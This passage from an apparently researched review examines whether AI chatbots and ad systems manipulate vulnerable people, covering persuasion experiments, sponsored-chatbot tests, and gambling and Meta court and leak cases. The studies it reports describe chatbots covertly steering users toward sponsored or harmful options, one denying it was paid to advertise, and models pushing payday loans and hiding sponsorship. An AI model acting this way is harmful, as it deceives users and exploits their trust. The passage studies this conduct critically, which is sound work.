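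Another 800 people chose between AI-generated and human-made advertisements that used general techniques, such as expert endorsement or limited-time offers, without tailoring. They preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time. GPT-3.5's earlier advertisements, which were tailored to personality, were chosen 51.1% of the time. The later advertisements came from much newer models and included pictures, so the difference doesn't show that general techniques work better than tailoring.

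*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants read six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. A language model wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different person. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might see an appeal meant for a young left-wing woman with no religion.

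In the first study, with 658 participants, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 participants, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus, about a quarter of a cent more than generic posts, which received 11.1%. Wrongly tailored posts received 11.0%. Both studies used the same posts from the language model, so the difference in results must come from the new human-written posts, the new participants or chance.

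The ratings showed a different pattern from the donations. In both studies, participants rated the model's tailored posts no more persuasive than its generic ones, but its wrongly tailored posts clearly less persuasive. A wrong guess about a reader may therefore hurt a seller, which would make the weak detectors in the prediction studies less valuable. In the second study, though, wrong guesses barely reduced donations.

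### Why the results differ

These experiments report their results in different units, which makes them seem to disagree more than they do. The table roughly converts each result to a common measure, d, which is how many standard deviations a tailored message would have to shift everyone's inclination to say yes to produce that result. The conversion assumes that this inclination follows a bell curve and that people buy when it passes some threshold t, measured in standard deviations above the average. The share who buy is then 1 − Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the share of the curve below t. A message that shifts everyone by d changes that share to 1 − Φ(t − d).

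| Experiment | Result of tailoring | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, beauty retailer | 15 purchases per 100,000 women instead of 10 | 0.11 |
| Salvi and colleagues, AI debates | 48.7% higher odds of greater agreement | 0.22 (range −0.02 to 0.45) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 0.43 points out of 100 | 0.02, if opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points |
| Caffier and colleagues, second study | 13.7% of the bonus instead of 11.1% | 0.12 |

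The 54% rise in the retailer's purchases reflects a shift about as small as the one in the donation study. It looks large because hardly anyone was buying, and a small shift of the whole curve greatly changes the share of people at its far end. If half the women had already been buying, the same shift would have raised the share only from 50% to 54%. Even the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found would increase purchases as rare as the retailer's by about 7%, which many advertisers would be glad to have. These calculations depend on the bell curve, and a change of opinion about a political issue may not carry over to shopping.

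Studies also differ in whether they measure behaviour or ask people what they think. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which had people rate political advertisements in a Facebook format, defends ratings by citing a correlation of 0.41 between them and attitudes or intentions. That correlation is only moderate, and an intention does not always lead to a purchase. Researchers usually test remedies with ratings too. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of political advertisements matched to personality.

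The data used for tailoring probably matter more. Age, education, party and personality change slowly or not at all, and are little help in predicting what a person wants tonight. In the earlier example, a man unsubscribes from a shop and gets a 40% discount within the hour. The useful information there is that he has just unsubscribed. None of these experiments tailored a message to a passing state such as exhaustion or grief, so their small effects don't show how well that would work.

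Most of the experiments also deliver only one message or conversation, while a marketing system can try again every day. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, so the effects of repeated contact could add up, though people may equally get bored with it. Repetition also lets a system correct itself. A language model asked to write for a young religious woman relies on a general idea of such women, whereas an agent with sales data can drop an idea that doesn't sell. Hackenburg and colleagues partly tested this by selecting replies with the help of a model that had learned from earlier conversations what changed people's minds, but personal data still added less than a point.

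### Would people in distress respond more?

The online shop example assumed a much larger effect than any of these. Its urgent message raised sales to compulsive buyers from 2% to 10%, a shift of 0.77 on the same scale. If the message shifted them by only 0.12, as in the donation study, it would convert about 2.7% of them while still halving sales to everyone else. It would then raise total sales only in a group where at least about three in five people were buying compulsively, instead of one in nine. In the earlier comparison of detectors, even the betting-account model reached a share of only 12%.

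Exploiting distress is therefore profitable in this example only if distressed people respond to pressure far more strongly than ordinary people respond to tailoring. They may well, because mania and addiction change how people spend in a way that extraversion doesn't. But none of these experiments recruited people because of a diagnosis or tested a message designed to exploit a psychological vulnerability. The closest evidence comes from neurotic readers of a phone advertisement.

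Large studies don't show how messages affect people with mental disorders, because they report averages across all participants. Thousands of the people who talked to Hackenburg's models probably had a mental disorder. If a message shifted 3% of an audience by 0.77 and had no effect on anyone else, the average shift would be 0.02, about the same as in Hackenburg's study. Nothing in the study suggests this happened, but the average can't rule it out.

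*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. It offers little evidence on tailoring, because only one of its 12 comparisons involved personalisation, and that one came from the debates by Salvi and colleagues. None of the comparisons concerned advertising, and only one measured behaviour rather than attitudes or intentions. The meta-analysis included only studies that compared an AI with human persuaders, and its selection ended in May 2025. Experiments on chatbots that promote sponsored products have since measured choices more directly.

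The gap exists partly for ethical reasons. An ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers send casino offers to people with a gambling addiction to see how much more they lose. Matz and colleagues began with consumer products because these were less controversial, and warned that someone could aim casino advertisements at people with traits linked to problem gambling. They also suggested using the same methods to direct people with early signs of depression towards professional help.

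Researchers could learn much of the same thing by reducing marketing pressure. A betting company could stop sending bonus offers to a random half of the customers whose accounts resemble those of problem gamblers, then compare the two halves' deposits. If offers affect these customers unusually strongly, their deposits should fall further than those of other customers in a similar trial. Meta's lift tests similarly withhold advertisements from random control groups, but to measure sales.

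## Experiments on people: can a chatbot steer choices unnoticed?

A chatbot may be able to change what people choose without knowing anything about them beforehand. Someone who asks it to recommend a product sees only the options it mentions, described in its words, and usually can't tell whether a company has paid for a favourable description. Several research teams have measured how much this changes people's choices and how often they notice.

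### The book experiment

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. A random fifth of the books they saw counted as "sponsored", so these were on average no better or worse than the rest.

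One group used an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received five books, one of them sponsored. Each group had about 400 people.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
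| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so the search page had almost no effect. The chatbot did not do significantly better when it merely listed sponsored books first. Telling it to argue for those books produced the large effect, and the five models did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

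On the scale used earlier for tailoring, the rise from 26.8% to 61.2% is a shift of about 0.9, compared with 0.02 to 0.22 in the tailoring experiments and an assumed 0.77 for compulsive buyers in the online shop example. But these readers had to pick a book, the books were free, and the chatbot had found several that matched their request. Steering someone's choice between similar free books is much easier than getting them to spend money they would otherwise have kept.

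To measure detection, the researchers asked participants after the task whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's detection score was the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuading chatbot reported any bias, but about 80% of the books named by those who did were sponsored.

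The chatbot rarely lied to promote sponsored books. False praise was only three percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others, while superlatives and emotional language were 96 points more common. The two techniques most closely linked with success made the other books look worse, either by adding caveats or by describing them in a flat, unappealing way. Linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes came third. These are correlations, and the chatbot may have used more enthusiastic language with readers who were already keen on a sponsored book. Still, a filter that checks for false claims would miss most of this behaviour, because a dull description of a good book can be accurate.

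More than three quarters of readers did not notice the chatbot's bias, even when it made no effort to hide it. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its aim, it described the books more evenly and persuaded fewer people. A system rewarded only for sales might therefore never learn to conceal its bias.

### Labels and advertisements inside the answer

In the labelled version, the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books, and put the word "Sponsored" next to each promoted book. The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower than without the warning and labels, a difference that was not statistically significant.

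The labels may still have had some effect. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, and a rough calculation from their margins of error puts the change in the share of readers choosing a sponsored book between a 12-point fall and a one-point rise. They also ran the labelled version two to three weeks after the unlabelled one, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But even with a 12-point fall, nearly half of readers would still choose a sponsored book, more than twice the share who did so with the search page.

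The detection score in this group was only 35.1%, even though the promotions were labelled on screen. The question was about bias, and some readers may have seen the labels without regarding a labelled promotion as bias.

An earlier study also found that people overlook labels. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inferred each user's interests and personality from the conversation, picked a product related to the topic, and mentioned it in the answer. They gave 179 people a few everyday tasks, such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and others saw advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply.

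About half of the people who had the link didn't notice it, and only a handful clicked it. Many more asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop. One participant reported asking the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise and being told it was not. In another case, the chatbot inserted praise for Canva, a design tool, into a teacher's cover letter.

People who received unlabelled advertisements from GPT-4o, the better of the two models, rated the chatbot more credible and helpful than did people who received none. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. Once the researchers raised the subject of advertising, many participants called the practice manipulative.

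Each group had only about 30 people, so the differences in ratings are uncertain. The chatbot also advertised in every reply where the product was even remotely relevant, which a real company might not do. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) concluded that chatbots could easily be used for covert advertising. The study supports that conclusion as far as what people notice, but it did not measure whether anyone bought anything.

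Neither experiment reproduces the way ChatGPT shows ads. OpenAI puts labelled ads below the answer, which is closer to the chatbot that only placed sponsored books first. A sponsored agent that a business has told to sell its products is closer to the labelled chatbot that tried to persuade people, because the user knows who is paying and the agent still argues for one side.

### Keeping the book

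Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people valued the books they had been steered towards. After choosing, each participant could keep the book or swap it for one dollar. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again.

Most people took the dollar the first time. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. After the explanation, the share keeping it fell by about five points in each of the three groups with a persuading chatbot, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by a non-significant 1.2 points with the search page. If 35% of a group had kept the book, a five-point fall means about one person in seven who had kept it changed their mind.

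This makes it less clear that readers were harmed. By the rough test suggested earlier, most of the readers who had kept their books seem not to have been manipulated, because they still preferred the book to the money after learning that the chatbot had been promoting certain titles. They may have been reluctant to reverse a decision, but a reader who ends up with a novel she wants to read has not been harmed much.

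The result is weaker evidence of satisfaction than it first appears. About two thirds of participants valued their free book so little that they gave it up for a dollar, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. They no longer had a book to reconsider when they learned about the sponsorship. The comparison between groups is also too imprecise to show whether people valued the books that the chatbot talked them into. Roughly 39 more people in every hundred chose a sponsored book with the persuading chatbot than with search. If 25% of those 39 had kept their books instead of 35%, the rate for the whole group would have fallen by only four points, which a study of this size would probably have missed.

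The design also made serious harm unlikely. Sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were usually about as good a match as the alternatives. In a real shop, a sponsor may pay for promotion because its product is overpriced or sells badly without help.

The chatbot's persuasion changed which book people chose, but it did not make them significantly more likely to keep a book at all. The second result may be the most relevant to the argument about compulsive spending.

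### When the promoted option is a bad one

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately made the promoted options worse. They gave 233 people short scenarios about either money or emotions. In the financial scenarios, participants imagined choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or an online clothes shop. One of the four options suited the imagined customer best. Of the others, one might not exist, one was over budget and had needless features, and one looked cheap but had a subscription that would cost more in the long run. The emotional scenarios offered one good way of handling a problem, such as criticism at work, and three bad ones, such as blaming oneself.

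Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. A neutral version of the chatbot tried to help. A manipulative version had a secret target among the bad options and was told it would earn 100 points for getting the user to prefer that option. A third version had the same target and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology. All three versions had the participant's scores on a short personality test.

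In the financial scenarios, people moved to a harmful option about 60% of the time with either manipulative chatbot. For the neutral chatbot, the paper reports two different figures, 28% and 36%. In the emotional scenarios, people moved to a harmful option about 42% of the time with the manipulative chatbots and 13% with the neutral one. Most participants still described the manipulative chatbots as helpful. In the financial scenarios, though, 13% of those who used the simpler manipulative version and 29% of those who used the version with the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked.

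A chatbot with only a hidden goal moved about as many people to a harmful option as one that also had the list of techniques. But participants were playing the part of a customer, so agreeing with the chatbot had no real consequences for them.

The largest study of this kind is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The topics were public policy, investment and health supplements, and on each one the model secretly argued for one side. One version had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and another had instructions not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read one-sided cards instead.

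The study included small decisions that participants believed were real. In the investment task, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a bonus of about a dollar on their plan. Both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to stake the bonus. The health results were much weaker. The manipulative version reversed more people's preferences between two supplements than the cards did, but neither version made people significantly more likely to give up part of their bonus for a trial. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model duller on health topics, and that the health cards, which looked like customer reviews, were unusually persuasive.

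As in the study by Sabour and colleagues, adding manipulative techniques usually made little difference. In the policy conversations, the model used them in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not, yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were weakly correlated with less persuasion, while attacks on other people and attempts to create doubt were weakly correlated with more. The model may have used guilt when it was already failing to persuade. Because the comparison group read cards instead of talking to an impartial chatbot, the study doesn't show how much of the effect came from the hidden goal and how much from having a conversation.

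### Whose side does the chatbot take?

In all these experiments on people, researchers told a model to promote something. A company might give a vaguer instruction and leave the rest to the model. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models respond to such an instruction, without human participants. Each model acted as a travel assistant, with instructions that encouraged but did not require it to favour certain airlines. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as an alternative.

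Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 48.6% of people who seemed poor and 64.1% of people who seemed well off. When a customer could afford neither flight, the models still recommended the sponsored one in 31.5% of cases.

In another test, the customer had already asked for a flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Most models brought up a sponsored alternative, and on average they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times, which fits the finding that the book chatbots persuaded mostly by emphasis and omission.

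The test most relevant to the worry about vulnerable people involved payday loans, which are small, short-term loans at very high cost. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the model had instructions to promote a lender when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". A payday loan seldom benefits someone who is already in trouble, so every model could easily have declined without breaking the instruction. Nine of the ten models promoted the lender in at least 60% of their replies, while Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did.

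These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave better. In the tests with a hidden sales goal described earlier, GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pushed the goal. Users can also protect themselves by adding a short request. When *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of the work with ten open models and two from OpenAI, such a request cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average in the open models and to zero in OpenAI's. This takes little effort, but it only helps people who think of doing it, and most readers in the book experiment suspected nothing.

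### Reading a person's body

Unlike the tailoring experiments, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) tried to adapt a conversation to how the person was reacting at that moment. The small study put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against one of their opinions on subjects such as AI-generated art.

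In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received the measurements after each reply, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about this only after the first two conversations, one with the measurements and one without. They rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the measurements and 2.33 without. Across all four conversations, people moved at least one point towards the chatbot's opinion in 25 of 47 cases with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

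That is a large difference, but the measurements may not have caused it. The chatbot also had extra instructions whenever it had the data, and Wei and colleagues did not test the instructions without real data in the main study. With both, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more plain assertions, so people may have responded to its more confident style, and an invented heart rate might have worked just as well. The study doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly.

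The effect of telling people about the sensing is even less clear. Everyone was told halfway through, after two conversations. In the last two, persuasiveness ratings dropped and the advantage of sensing shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because people knew about the sensing or because they had already sat through two arguments in a headset. There was no clear drop in how much people actually changed their opinions.

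The study had only 24 participants, all recruited through a university and most debating in Mandarin, so the result justifies little more than a larger study. The debates were also about opinions rather than purchases, and few advertisers can measure people's pupils.

### What carries over to vulnerable people

None of these studies compared people with a mental disorder to people without one. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition, and Akbulut and colleagues left vulnerable groups, mental health and companionship to future research. The most relevant result is that people with lower self-esteem in Sabour's study were more likely to move to a harmful financial option (p = 0.03). The researchers collected more than a dozen facts about each participant, including personality, social support and employment, so one result at that significance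 level could easily be due to chance.

Some of the findings probably carry over to people who are depressed, grieving or manic. They use the same chatbots as everyone else, and there is no obvious reason they would be better at spotting biased advice. The book chatbot could also steer people without detecting any weakness in them. A vulnerable person could therefore be harmed without the first two steps of the worry, by getting the same slanted recommendation as everyone else and having more to lose from it.

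Distressed people could plausibly be easier or harder to steer than others, but either claim is a guess. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening may trust its recommendations more than a new user would. Someone with depression may not care enough about any product to be persuaded, and someone in a manic state may be too impatient to listen.

Researchers could test this fairly safely, because a free novel is unlikely to hurt anyone. They could repeat the book experiment with a standard depression questionnaire added, but they would need more people. If a tenth of the 400 people who talked to the persuading chatbot had been depressed, the original study could reliably have detected only a gap of more than 20 points between them and the rest. Detecting a ten-point gap would take about 2,000 people, or about 750 if the researchers recruited equal numbers with and without depression.

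However, an experiment with a harmless book can't show what happens when the product is dangerous. The models that Wu and colleagues tested recommended payday loans to a simulated person in financial trouble, and real people in the DeepMind study followed a chatbot's investment advice with about a dollar at stake. Neither study shows how many people desperate for money would take out a payday loan.

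## The record of deployed systems: audits, leaked documents and court cases

Lawsuits, leaks and outside audits occasionally reveal how companies market risky products to people who are in no state to judge them. This evidence comes from real products and, in the court cases, from customers who were losing their own money. But it is patchy. Outsiders hardly ever get to examine the software that picked the audience, and most of the systems are older than today's agents. In each case it matters whether a machine or a person made the decisive choice, because a sales team that deliberately exploits a weakness is a much older problem than a machine that does so.

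### A problem gambler at Sky Betting and Gaming

The most detailed account comes from an English court case, RTM v Bonne Terre. RTM is the courts' pseudonym for a man who gambled compulsively with Sky Betting and Gaming, an online betting company, in 2017 and 2018. He lost more than £45,000 over ten years, according to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling*. After he recovered, he sued the company, arguing that it had used his data unlawfully to send him marketing that made him gamble and lose more.

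Bailiwick Express reported his evidence that, at the time, he had run out of money, was paying off loans and put any winnings straight back into betting. He said he had started to think about suicide as the only way out.

According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, the company kept about 500 data points on each customer, including him, and updated them in real time. It calculated some of these itself, such as a customer's favourite time of day for gambling and whether the customer was "high value". It also received data from other companies, including 19,000 data points from Iovation, a fraud-prevention company. The Iovation data may therefore have little to do with marketing.

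Marketing staff used the data to divide customers into groups for each campaign and to build propensity models, which predict how likely a customer is to do something. Decision Marketing describes three kinds. The first predicted whether customers who bet on sport outside matches would also bet during them, and the second predicted whether bingo players would try side games. The third flagged customers with abnormally high activity on a product so that the company could improve its offers to them. The third kind is the most troubling, because addiction also tends to appear in a betting company's records as abnormally high activity.

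*RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (Warby, 2026), the lead judgment on appeal, describes how the company came to send RTM direct marketing. He activated his account in April 2017 and at first received none. On 26 July the company's system recorded a change in his preferences, and the marketing started two days later. He couldn't remember opting in. The company's records show that he ticked every box when it asked customers to confirm their choices in April 2018. He said he hadn't read the policy, and that if he ticked anything it was to make the text go away.

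In August 2018 the company selected him for 114 email campaigns, nearly four a day, and some of the offers were open only briefly. The trial judge found that he was very responsive to marketing, even while he was already playing. His responses became part of the data the marketing team used to judge its campaigns.

The company also had a safeguard meant to stop marketing to customers at risk. It never stopped the marketing to RTM, because its financial triggers were too high for a man of his modest means to reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get. For example, a hypothetical trigger of £5,000 in monthly losses would never flag someone who earns £1,800 a month and loses all of it. A trigger based on the share of income lost would flag that person, but only if the company knew their income. The company eventually suspended RTM's account for safer-gambling reasons in late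 2018 or early 2019, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1428* (2026).

Models scored the customers, staff planned the campaigns, and someone had to decide where to put the triggers. It is unclear how much of the selection for each campaign was automatic, but the system was not an agent that worked out its own plan.

The case still supports one part of the worry. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive "high-value" customers might also be the ones most at risk of harm. This fits Heirene and colleagues' Australian data, which suggested that a company can single out addicted customers simply by looking for its best ones. But wealthy people who enjoy betting would also be labelled "high-value", and the evidence doesn't show that the models learned to treat addicted customers differently from them.

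### What the courts decided

In January 2025 the High Court ruled for RTM. Mrs Justice Collins Rice accepted that he had clicked the buttons, but found that his addiction had impaired his ability to choose freely. His consent to the tracking and marketing therefore did not meet the standard required by data-protection law, so both were unlawful.

When the judge called the profiling "parasitic", a word that newspapers reported, she meant that it depended on the collection of the data and the delivery of the marketing. It had no separate purpose for RTM and so no separate legal justification. She was not using the word to accuse the company of exploiting an addict, but she was much more critical of it elsewhere. She accepted that RTM was astounded to learn how much the company had done to turn his own behaviour into marketing aimed at him, and said that it was using a record of behaviour he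 already knew to be out of control to encourage more of it.

The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on all five grounds in April 2026. Warby explains that the test of consent is objective. A company must show that the customer did something that clearly signified agreement, and that this agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove the customer's state of mind, and the court need not ask whether an addiction weakened his ability to decide. Two factual points in the judgment are also relevant to how the marketing worked.

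The first concerns cookies, the small files that websites use to track browsers. There was no evidence that the company had used data from cookies to personalise the emails, calls and offers that RTM complained about. It built its profiles mainly from his transactions. Blocking cookies would have done little to protect him, because a betting company can learn most of what it needs from a customer's bets.

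The second is that the trial judge never found that the company had grounds to know RTM was a problem gambler. The company's lawyers had conceded that if it did have such grounds, it could not rely on its own commercial interests to justify marketing to him. This leaves a gap when a model scores a man as valuable because he gambles compulsively, since it can do so without anyone at the company forming a belief about his health.

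RTM's claims that the company used his data unfairly and broke other data-protection principles remain undecided. In September 2026 the UK Supreme Court also gave him permission for part of a further appeal (*Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, 2026). One question in that appeal is whether consent has a subjective element after all.

No court has yet decided whether the marketing made him gamble more, the question that matters most for the third of the four steps. The trial judge left causation and compensation for a later hearing. A compulsive gambler might have lost the same money without the marketing emails. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* (2025) warned after he won that he might still not recover substantial losses, because causation is a common difficulty in gambling claims.

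His account allows a rough comparison, because he received no direct marketing for about the first three months. A jump in his deposits after 28 July 2017 would suggest that the marketing had an effect, but would not prove it, since he may have opted in because he was already gambling more. A randomised trial like the one suggested earlier would be a stronger test.

The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, had investigated the same company separately. In September 2024 it reprimanded the company for using advertising cookies to process people's data without consent over seven weeks in early 2023. Computer Weekly reports that the regulator found no evidence of deliberate targeting of vulnerable gamblers, which is compatible with everything in RTM's case.

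A second English case followed the death of Luke Ashton, who had a gambling disorder and died by suicide in April 2021. Claims Journal's *UK’s Betfair Fighting Landmark Lawsuit on Duty of Care to Gamblers* (2026), published during the trial, reported his family's allegations that the betting company Betfair had encouraged him to bet, and that this worsened his disorder and caused or contributed to his death. Betfair denied this. The High Court dismissed the claim in November 2026. Tupikova's *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (2026) reports that the court refused to turn the gambling regulator's code into a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming someone.

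*Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) reports that the lawyer Bethan Lloyd thinks the ruling matters mainly because it narrows when a company can be held to have known about a customer's disorder. Her firm represented Sky Betting and Gaming in the RTM appeal, so she isn't neutral, but the two cases are consistent on this point. If liability depends on what a company knew, a company that never looks for signs of addiction may be safer in court than one that looks and acts too late.

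### Facebook and teenagers' moods

A social network has much more varied data about its users than a betting company does. In May 2017 the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked document that two of Facebook's Australian executives had written for a large bank. It described how Facebook could work out from posts, photos and other activity when young people felt "stressed", "anxious", "insecure" or "worthless", or needed a confidence boost. The analysis covered 6.4 million people, including 1.9 million high-school students.

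Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state. It said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had ever used them to target advertisements. It also admitted that the research had not gone through the company's normal review.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, contradicted this when she testified to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She said the company could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared that information with advertisers. In her example, a girl who deleted a selfie might see an advertisement for a beauty product, because the deletion suggested she felt bad about her looks. Meta said her testimony was "divorced from reality and riddled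 with false claims".

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The document reportedly included advice on how young people's feelings change over the week, and described Monday to Thursday as a time for building confidence. A bank could schedule its advertisements around that pattern using only aggregated data, without any tool for targeting individuals. This would still be an attempt to profit from insecurity, but a crude one, because confident teenagers would see the same advertisements as insecure ones.

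The selfie example is a much more serious allegation, because it involves reacting to one girl at one moment. Wynn-Williams testified under oath, which gives her account some weight. But she worked on policy, not on the advertising system, testified about eight years after the leak, and had just published a memoir critical of the company. Records of an advertising campaign that targeted girls when they deleted selfies would be far better evidence than her statement or Meta's denial.

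The document is good evidence that people at Facebook saw commercial value in young people's low moods and thought the company could detect them. It is weaker evidence that the detection worked, because it is a sales presentation and salespeople have a reason to exaggerate. Some detection was possible even if the presentation is unreliable, given the modest accuracy that Eichstaedt and colleagues achieved with Facebook posts.

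In this case people made the choice, by writing a pitch about emotions. Facebook's denial therefore largely does not address the automated part of the system, because delivery optimisation can respond to low moods without labelling them.

### More scams for people who click on scams

In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported better evidence about automated delivery, drawn from Meta's internal documents, in *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*. In late 2024, Meta had projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Another document estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which is between four and five for each of its more than three billion daily users.

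The documents also noted that users who clicked on scam advertisements were likely to see more of them. The personalisation system treated a click on an advertisement for a fake investment scheme much like a click on one for running shoes. The result was close to the "sucker lists" that Calo mentioned, though nobody at Meta seems to have planned it.

This is probably the clearest documented example of a deployed system learning to use a weakness that nobody had programmed it to look for. The evidence comes from the company's own staff, who could see the system from the inside. However, Reuters gave no figure for how many more scams these users saw, and some people click on suspicious advertisements out of curiosity without losing money. Being easily deceived also isn't a mental disorder, although people who are manic, lonely or desperate for money may well be easier to deceive.

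People decided what to do next. According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Below that level, it charged suspected fraudsters more to win an auction. In the auction described earlier, an advertiser whose score the platform halves must bid twice as much for the same slot. Meta said it aimed to make suspected fraudsters less competitive. The penalty should reduce the number of scams, but the platform earns more from each one that still gets through. The scams that can afford the higher price are likely to be those that take the most money from their victims.

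Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents presented "a selective view", and called the 10% estimate rough and too broad. He said the company had later concluded that the true figure was lower, but would not disclose it. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half over 18 months. Selectivity is a fair complaint about any leak, because the leaker chooses the documents. It applies more to the revenue estimate than to the point about clicks, which follows from how such a system works.

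### Auditing advertisements from the outside

Researchers without access to internal documents can ask users to record what they see. In *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) followed 132 Facebook users for three months, sorted over 32,000 of the advertisements they saw into types, and asked for their opinions of the advertisements. The answers pointed to four problematic types, including deceptive advertisements and clickbait. Older participants and members of minority groups were especially likely to see these types.

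The team then tried to work out whether advertisers or Facebook had caused the difference. Advertisers had set no specific targeting for 22% of the problematic advertisements. If an advertiser accepts any adult in the country and the advertisement still reaches mostly older people, the platform's delivery system is the most likely reason. This is delivery optimisation working as intended, since older people may have clicked on such advertisements more often in the past.

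For the other 78%, advertisers had narrowed the audience in some way, so both they and the platform could have contributed. The panel of 132 people was large enough to find a difference between older and younger users, but it would include only a handful with a particular disorder. Ali and colleagues compared people by demographic traits, so their study shows that delivery can concentrate bad advertisements on some groups, but not whether it concentrates them on people who are unwell.

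For *The Distressing Ads That Persist*, Gak, Olojo and Salehi (2022) interviewed people with a history of dieting, body stigma and disordered eating about the weight-loss advertisements they saw online. Participants said that these reinforced their low self-esteem and made them more anxious about food and exercise. Some had found ways to resist or avoid the advertisements.

Gak and colleagues partly blame the persistence of personal data. Someone who searched obsessively for diets during an illness leaves a record of strong interest in weight loss, and an advertising system may keep using it after she has recovered. A relapse and a healthy wish to lose a few kilos produce the same searches, so the system can't distinguish between them. Advertisers chose to sell weight-loss products, but an automated system probably selected her to see the ads.

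Interviews can't support a stronger claim than "probably" on that point. Weight-loss advertisements are very common, and people who have had an eating disorder are more likely than others to notice and remember them. Without a comparison group, the study can't show that its participants saw more of these advertisements than anyone else did. It is much better evidence of how the advertisements felt to participants, which matters even if everyone sees the same number.

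Auditing advertisements in a chatbot would be harder than auditing a Facebook feed. The advertisements depend on the conversation, so participants would have to share their private chats, and people in distress may be the least willing. Researchers could instead open pairs of test accounts and hold scripted conversations that differ only in the user's mood. For example, both accounts could ask how to spend a free evening, but only one would mention having lost a job and not sleeping. Any consistent difference in the advertisements would come from how the system responds to the user's mood. This would test OpenAI's promise to keep advertisements away from sensitive conversations, although it would miss whatever the system learns from months of real use.

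### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

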